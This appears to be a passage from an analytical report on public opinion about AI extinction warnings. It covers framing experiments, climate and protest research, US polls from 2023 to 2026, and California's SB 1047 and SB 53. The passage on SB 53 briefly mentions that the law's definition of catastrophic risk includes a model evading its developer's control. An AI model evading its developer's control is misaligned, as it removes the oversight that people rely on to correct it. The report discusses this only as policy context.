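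Several of the people who ran these tests campaign on the issue, and their results tend to suit their strategies. The Existential Risk Observatory and Soares want the public to hear about extinction, and both found that people who hear about it become more worried. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise people through everyday harms, and found that these motivate people best. Both findings can be true, since they answer different questions, and neither is a reason to suspect cheating. But each group chose a question that its own approach was likely to do well on. Hoes and Gilardi, who ran the largest study, had less at stake.

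The last column is nearly empty. None of the studies in the table measured whether readers of an extinction warning thought its author honest, sane or fit to advise a government. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* covers trust in the technology, through two German experiments in which people saw a message about either risk or progress and were asked how they judged AI as a source of information. The closest evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for which 111 AI experts were asked, among other things, to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One expressed a fairly polite disagreement about priorities, writing that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and not an evil AI.

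No study reviewed here reports any of three comparisons that would bear directly on the dispute over messages: the same warning with and without the word "doomer", a pause call against a demand for safety standards, and a warning with and without a stated p(doom). AI Impacts came closest to the third, by accident. A reader pointed out that its argument from expert opinion mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%. Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so the experts' figure may have reassured them. If so, campaigners who quote a p(doom) of 5% to alarm people could reassure them instead.

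The other two comparisons would be easy to set up. Everyone could read the same paragraph by a researcher about why AI might escape human control. A random half would learn that she wants companies to stop training larger models, and the other half that she wants them to pass safety tests. In a separate random split, half would see a journalist introduce her as an "AI researcher" and half as an "AI doomer". If solution aversion affects people's judgment, those who read about the pause should rate the danger as smaller, despite seeing the same evidence. If the label itself is harmful, those who saw "doomer" should trust her less, whichever policy she wants.

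Such an experiment would need around 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points, about what Bingaman and colleagues found for their frightening sentence. The third and largest of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had about 1,200 in each group, enough to reliably detect a gap of about six points. A message that turned 2% of voters against a bill could matter in a close legislature, but probably no study in the table was large enough to detect an effect that small.

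## Experiments on backlash from climate and protest research

Psychologists and political scientists have made some comparisons on other subjects, mostly climate change, that nobody has yet made with messages about AI. They have varied the remedy that goes with a warning, how bleak the warning is, how a movement's extremists behave and which party a speaker belongs to. The results suggest several ways a message could provoke opposition, but they don't transfer directly to AI. Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for years when most of these experiments took place, whereas in 2023 few people had a settled view of AI risk and neither party was closely identified with the issue.

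### Doubting a danger because of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, described four studies of people who doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Three were about environmental science. In the best-known one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement on global warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Some then read about a remedy involving government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of Republicans who read about the free-market remedy. The remedy made no difference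 to what Democrats believed.

In the fourth study, on crime, liberals did the same thing. Supporters of gun control were more inclined to play down violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay acknowledged that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. It is also unclear whether the remedy itself put Republicans off. Campbell told VICE News that the effect was "about ideology not about party membership", but Americans associate carbon taxes with Democrats, so a Republican who reads about one may conclude that the message comes from a Democrat. Ideology and party are hard to separate in this field. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, cited a meta-analysis that found both to be among the best predictors of whether someone plays down climate change.

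If solution aversion works the same way for AI, a pause call should lead the people who most dislike a pause to play down the danger, and those people are not necessarily conservatives. AI engineers would lose their projects and investors their returns, while most voters would hardly notice a pause. Solution aversion could therefore be strong in Silicon Valley and weak elsewhere, which would produce loud, well-funded opposition without much change in the polls.

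It also can't explain critics such as Margaret Mitchell, who had no general dislike of regulation.

### Frightening people

A warning may also be too bleak for people to believe. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) suggested that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the prediction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes their first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming.

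In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reported that people who unscrambled the reassuring sentences were 29% more sceptical about climate change and 21% less willing to act on it.

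These experiments are small for how heavily campaigners have relied on them. With 22 or 23 people in each group, a few unusual participants could account for much of the gap. The two endings in the first experiment also differed in more than gloom. Only one offered solutions, so students may have resisted the apocalyptic version because it left them with nothing to do.

A much larger study had more mixed results. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text, which said that warming was happening faster than scientists had thought and that anyone worrying mainly about polar bears and rising seas had barely begun to grasp the danger. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

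The gloomy text was the best of the 11 at getting people to say they would share climate information on social media, with 12.1% more sharing than in the control group. It worked even on people who generally doubted climate change. On average it did not reduce support for climate policies, but it did among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. Few participants were in that group, since average belief was about 86 on a 100-point scale. The researchers also estimated initial belief with a statistical model, because they had not measured it before people read the gloomy text.

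Participants could then earn up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers for ones that fitted a rule. People who had read the gloomy text earned fewer. Impatience may explain some of this, since the texts and exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. The gloomy text also made people more willing to post but turned some doubters further against the policies, so how widely a warning spreads may be a poor measure of whether it works.

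Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer, and they mostly find that fear persuades. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended, so a typical person who saw one ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

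The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Frightening messages without such assurance still had a positive effect on average, although some psychologists had predicted that they would backfire. A later meta-analysis found that telling people they were capable of following the advice added nothing, so the assurance that the advice works may be what helps.

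Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared high levels of fear with moderate ones, though only 21 samples allowed this comparison. The difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so extra fear had no clear effect in either direction. They also found no reliable support for predictions that mentioning death makes some messages less effective, which is some evidence against the Seismic Foundation's idea that people push away reminders of death.

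An average can hide a lot of variation, though. In a tiny study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 without assurance and 1.40 with it. Witte and Allen's older review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), concluded that people react most defensively when they feel strong fear and have little sense that anything will help. Changing what people do is also harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, but only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that one, a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

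This research predicts that extinction warnings will usually persuade, as they did in most of the experiments on AI, and that they will work better with a remedy attached. The second prediction conflicts with solution aversion. A pause call should help by giving frightened people something to support, but it also gives people who hate the idea a reason to deny the danger. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the audience. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 proposed no remedy, so it avoided solution aversion but gave the public nothing to do.

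Most of the health studies were about things people could do for themselves, such as having a screening test or wearing a bicycle helmet. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. People can't protect themselves from extinction by AI in that way. They can write to a legislator, but they'll probably never know whether it helped.

Health warnings also don't normally come from the people selling the product, whereas some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who are selling it and expanding their business. Research on fear appeals offers little guidance on how people would respond to warnings like these.

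### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

People who want modest rules for AI have a particular reason to worry about extremists, whose unpopularity might spread to the rest of the movement. But in two experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that extremists can increase support for a movement's moderates, at least for one sort of extremism.

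In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The descriptions also varied in whether its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. The table shows average support for the moderate group, out of 100.

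| Climate Action Today's demand | It used peaceful tactics | It used violent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. The more extreme demand had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. An experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people produced a similar result. In both cases the gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats. The violence also didn't lower support for climate policies in general.

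The extremists themselves were less popular. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human consumption of animals scored 2.53 out of 7 for support, while one that wanted better conditions on farms scored 4.46. Extreme goals reduced support about twice as much as extreme tactics did.

Yudkowsky's TIME article made an extreme demand by peaceful means. The closest match is the group that held teach-ins and wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year. By that comparison, the article should have reduced support for Yudkowsky himself and had little effect on support for people asking for audits and safety tests. Sympathisers who hoped he would make them look reasonable, or feared he would discredit them, may have overestimated the article's effect. But air strikes are violent, and someone who knew only that he had "called for violence" might have judged his demand as if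 it were a violent tactic.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments also favoured the moderates in two ways. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues thought that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuaded the public of this. Calling everyone from Yudkowsky to the supporters of safety reports a "doomer" is an attempt to do that. Opponents could also point to real links, since Nate Soares signed the pause letter while running the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

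The firebombing of Sam Altman's home is closer to the violence in these experiments, but it was apparently the act of one man rather than an organisation's tactic. If the public links it to "doomers" in general, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane did, moderates will probably share the blame.

### Who delivers the message

Research on party cues offers the main alternative to explanations based on wording. Merkley and Stecula, who traced Republican doubt about climate change to statements by leading Democrats, relied partly on the order of events. According to Big Think's summary, scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democrats spoke up more for climate science, but changes in opinion did not predict what politicians would say next. Democrats were therefore probably not just responding to growing doubt. But timing can't rule out a common cause. For example, a climate bill might prompt Democrats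 to give speeches and, soon afterwards, industry groups to attack it, which could raise scepticism.

Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that cues from politicians can make some people more sceptical.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. We would expect this if people learn to doubt climate change from politicians in the news and get their views on evolution elsewhere. Tesler also found that public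 opinion on warming varied with the amount of ideological rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment.

If the party-cue explanation holds for AI, the pause letter and the TIME article should not have divided voters by party in 2023, however provocative they were, because the warnings came mostly from scientists and company heads and Republicans had no prominent Democrat to react against. A gap should open only when party leaders take clear and opposing positions. President Trump gave Republicans a clear cue when he dismissed extinction fears in September 2026, but Josh Hawley's support for a data center moratorium is a cue in the opposite direction.

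Trump's remarks could also make Democrats more worried about AI without making Republicans less worried. Before the Iraq War, Democratic leaders gave mixed messages about invading, and many Democratic voters turned against the war because Republican leaders wanted it.

If voters come to follow their parties on AI, careful wording will do little to protect campaigners from backlash. Republicans who reject an extinction warning because Democrats repeat it could reject a warning about jobs or children for the same reason.

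## Opinion polls from 2023 to 2026

If the warnings of 2023 had turned the public against AI safety, support for restrictions should have fallen afterwards. If they had turned only Republicans against it, a gap between the parties should have opened. Both predictions are hard to check because pollsters have seldom asked the same question twice, and changing the answer options can shift support for a ban on advanced AI by 40 points.

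### Support for a pause

In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one, with most of the rest neutral. YouGov had recently found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Wording may explain some of the difference. One of YouGov's three versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. But in another YouGov version, which included a short statement of opposition, 60% still supported the pause.

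The public did not reject the pause call when it was new. Rethink Priorities found more support than opposition in every group it examined, and no difference between the political parties. Its poll did not ask about bombing data centers, so the results do not show how people reacted to the TIME article.

In September 2026, Politico polled over 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. That included 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. In contrast, 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits.

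The three-point difference between the polls does not show that support for a pause fell, overall or among Republicans, because the questions were too different. In spring 2023 the proposal in the news was for laboratories to pause voluntarily. Rethink Priorities suggested that this might be why the parties agreed, since someone who dislikes government orders can still approve of voluntary restraint. Politico asked respondents to weigh an outright pause against the benefits of continuing. Even identical wording would have described a different policy, because a pause in 2023 would have left people with GPT-4, while one in September 2026 would have left them with far more powerful systems.

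The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for bans depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose to bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was data centers with rules rather than without them. The institute supports regulation, and its "no regulation" option was easy to dislike because it made users solely responsible for illegal activity. The 63% therefore probably overstates support for a ban, but that wording doesn't explain why so few people chose the ban over standards.

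Most people also choose a middle course when polls offer one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% chose to slow down, and at most 23% wanted anything else. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, similarly concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

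Campaigners for a complete halt are therefore asking for more than most Americans want. But a halt has more support than the mockery might suggest, and rules have much more. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

### How many people expect a disaster

Estimates of how many Americans believe in an AI catastrophe vary even more than estimates of support for a pause. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses one such estimate, from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

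| Poll | Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023 | AI causes human extinction, with no deadline | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI causes human extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI causes human extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
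| Politico | September 2026 | Advanced AI destroys humanity | About two thirds see at least a moderate chance |

These polls don't reliably show whether belief in extinction rose or fell, because their questions differ in wording and time frame. Belief appears to fall by 17 points from YouGov's figure to The Argument's, and to triple from Rethink Priorities' 50-year figure to Politico's. A person who puts the risk at 15% might well call that a "moderate chance" but would not call it "likely", and a question with a deadline leaves out everyone who expects the disaster later.

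Repeated questions are more informative. Later in 2025, YouGov repeated its March question about how concerned people were about AI ending the human race, and found more concern. But Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could take "concerned" to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they personally feel. This ambiguity affects Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% answered only a little or not at all.

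Some people might also hide their fears because they don't want to seem unhinged. Rethink Priorities looked for signs of this by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people attribute to others the views they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who said they held the view themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their views, or just that people are bad at guessing what others think. Ridicule of "doomers" was more common by 2026, but 17% of Politico's respondents still said they were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity.

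Respondents were more hostile to some of the people giving the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had just called for a slowdown. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have both distrusted these leaders and had that concern. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt. These results are about company leaders, though, and voters may feel differently about academics or campaigners.

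When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Concern about survival therefore doesn't mean that people picture a machine rebelling. This is somewhat encouraging for people who present AI risk as a security issue, although a company that controls its models poorly makes both dangers worse.

### Opinion over time

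The longest useful series on the public as a whole also comes from Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier report from March with the same title, repeated several questions from April 2025. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI from 69% to 74%.

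By the end of September, after Jacob Coxon had resigned and the company heads had called for a slowdown, 53% expected more harm than good from AI. Neither event had a visible effect on the answers, which isn't very surprising because the question is about daily life, not survival. Still, the result counts against the idea that a burst of extinction talk irritates people and so makes them warm to AI.

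Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same people twice, first in February and March and then in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, well outside the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Both of these changes are small enough to be chance. Opposition to local data centers can therefore grow sharply without people becoming more pessimistic about AI.

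### Have the parties moved apart?

In 2023, Republicans were, if anything, more worried about AI than Democrats were. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that in a YouGov poll of registered voters that August, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats.

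The partisan gap then closed. Since 2021 Pew had been asking whether people felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that by June 2025 the shares were about equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Republican figure had dropped nine points since 2023, while Democrats' concern had grown steadily. The equal shares mark the point where these trends crossed, which the 2025 figures alone would not show.

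This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the messages of spring 2023 drove Republicans away, because Republicans were still the more concerned party that year. It fits better with the idea that voters took cues from their parties, since a Democratic president was issuing orders on AI in 2023 and a Republican president was promoting it by mid-2025. But other things also changed, including what AI products could do and who used them, so the order of events is only suggestive.

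In 2026 the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap, as did a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap.

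| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March | 49% | 28% | 21 |
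| Development should pause (Landymore) | September | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | July | 85% | 84% | 1 |

Much of the difference is in intensity. Adding the people who told Quinnipiac in March that they were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, and narrows the gap from 21 points to 11. Republicans mostly agree that AI is dangerous but are less alarmed by it. The format also matters, because the off-switch question asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement and gave no reason to disagree, and few people of any party will object to an off switch.

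Annenberg's two surveys provide the best evidence on the trend in 2026, and they suggest that the gap between Democrats and Republicans was no longer growing. On regulation, it went from 24 points to 22. On data centers, it went from 18 to 15, because Republican opposition rose from 39% to 54% while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. With roughly 500 Republicans and 650 Democrats in each survey, changes this small in the gap could easily be chance. The surveys ended in July, so they can't show whether President Trump's dismissal of extinction fears in September had any effect.

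The partisan gap on general concern may have opened between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of likely voters, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew had found a gap of one point, rather than nine, but the two polls used different samples and answer options. In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) judged that AI had not yet become a partisan issue.

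The parties disagree more about which goals should compete with safety than about safety itself. In the September Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, and Democrats to the environment. The parties also disagree about working with other countries, which matters for any international pause. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

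Neither party had clearly won the issue by the autumn, though two polls from late September differed. The Associated Press and NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% thought the Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought the Republicans would. The Associated Press and NORC let people answer "neither" or "both equally", but Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when someone volunteered it, so people without a real preference had to name a party, refuse to answer or object to the choice. Quinnipiac also interviewed registered voters, who at that time preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, and some of them probably just named the party they planned to vote for.

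### Worries that few people vote on

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction seems to make surprisingly little difference to how highly voters rank AI as a political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and didn't choose AI, only about 2% thought it likely and did choose AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen chose AI.

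Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thought the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compared it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but gave little idea how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The same survey's results on jobs gave a hint of this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which he and his colleagues described as the two already most exposed to AI.

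AI looks more important in polls that let people rate each issue separately. In March 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. But 86% were that concerned about inflation and 81% about health care, and AI also ranked below gun violence and political divisions. The post-election poll in which most voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor has the same weakness, because voters could say that about many factors.

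Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, which drew on surveys up to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but its low rank left it plenty of room to rise.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that had called AI researchers Luddites in 2015, attacked the report in *Polling as Propaganda*. The foundation described it as a Democratic Party messaging document and accused Blue Rose of offering false choices. One question made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited company profits, and encouraging companies to outcompete the world, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option won by 58% to 20%. The foundation is right that this reveals little, because many people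 would like both innovation and help for workers, and the second option had a much worse downside.

The foundation was also right to object to the advertisement at the end of the report, which told viewers that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It found no credible basis for that number, and Blue Rose was testing whether such videos won votes for Democrats, not measuring what people already thought.

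Other parts of the criticism are weaker. The foundation complained that Blue Rose primed respondents by describing the economy as "rigged for the elite". But much of the language it quoted comes from the report's own commentary, and the question itself let people choose between that description and the view that America is mostly fair to those who work hard. The foundation also wrote that Blue Rose had buried its most balanced result, 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development, beneath the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. The two results appear together in the report, and they come from different questions. Someone who doesn't expect AI to become more intelligent than humans can be optimistic about its development and still think that such AI would be harmful.

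A better criticism would have been that Blue Rose got two very different measures of optimism. In a January survey, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. The published answers to that question add up to only 86%, so it probably had a middle option whose results the report left out. When Blue Rose asked without a middle option, many undecided people apparently called themselves optimists. None of this casts much doubt on the ranking of issues, which doesn't depend on the disputed wording. That ranking put AI 29th, which suggests Blue Rose wasn't trying to exaggerate its importance.

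### Opposition too small for a poll

These polls rule out a large public backlash against AI safety. Majorities still want slower development and binding standards, and on the repeated questions, opinion moved towards regulation or didn't change. The polls could have missed a small loss of support, because the Associated Press and NORC's poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points and changes in wording can shift results by far more. They also can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Support for regulation might have grown faster, or not at all.

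Polls are even worse at detecting a backlash among people with power, because they count everyone equally. Congress has 535 members and the country has roughly 270 million adults, so only about one in 240 random samples of 2,140 adults would include a member of Congress. A few wealthy donors can pay for a national campaign. If the talk of air strikes had enraged only ten investors, they might have spent $100 million on the next election, and polls would not have detected their anger.

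Low salience also gives officials some freedom to ignore the majority. In Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A senator who votes against such guardrails may lose very few of these voters if they care more about prices or health care, and he may gain a donor who cares mainly about AI regulation. Any evidence of his reasons would be in his voting record and campaign funding.

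## Bills, agencies and candidates under different framings

Since 2024, politicians have dealt with AI measures under all three framings, and opponents have had to say publicly what they disliked about each. Their letters, vetoes and advertisements are better evidence of their motives than polls are, although people don't always give their real reasons.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the best-known bill about catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for an imminent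 threat to public safety. Wiener defined the harms as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, a much lower threshold than extinction. But one of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement.

State legislators still passed the bill, by 32 votes to 1 in the senate and 48 to 16 in the assembly, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*.

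Most of the companies' objections were about money and liability. The Markup (2024) quoted letters in which Meta said the bill would deter innovation, Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 startup founders said its vague language could "kill California tech". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener about fines of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and about developers having to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. It expected rising training costs to bring many startups under the law, warned that Chinese companies were catching up, and pointed out that bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already illegal.

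Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the clearest attack on the framing in a letter from the House Science Committee (2024). She thought the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. After legislators amended the bill later that month, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged great improvements but still opposed it, partly because it dealt with speculative misuse rather than scams or nonconsensual pornography. In a footnote, they said testimony by Emily Bender, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Two members of Congress were now opposing a binding bill with the 2023 argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

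Most of Lofgren's other objections would have applied to a fraud bill with the same provisions. She argued that nobody had yet developed reliable safety tests, that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off.

Some opponents attacked the bill's supporters. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who funded the Center for AI Safety. Others pointed to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money. Many of its members worry about AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Nancy Pelosi more politely called the bill "well-intentioned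 but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and used none of these labels. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, these objections support a broader law. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

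Newsom may have had other reasons. Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public and confrontational campaign against the bill, but Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the firm was only one of several major players and perhaps not the most influential. Nobody knows what would have happened if Wiener had presented the same audits, fines and shutdown requirement as protection against fraud. The objections suggest that most of the companies would have fought that bill too, but that Lofgren would have had one fewer reason to oppose it.

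### The narrower laws of 2025

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

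From SB 1047 to SB 53, the framing changed less than the content. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law so that the companies would compete on equal terms. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, which is closer to the extinction framing than the harms listed in SB 1047. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview with Zeff, Wiener still described the conversation about AI as "in some ways, existential".

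Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models, but the new law, SB 53, does too. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Either the focus on size was not the deciding reason for his veto, or he minded it less in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

The circumstances had changed too. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and by the time they reported, OpenAI and Anthropic were describing worrying jumps in their own models' capabilities. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Republicans in Congress had also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, which may have made signing the bill more attractive to a Democratic governor.

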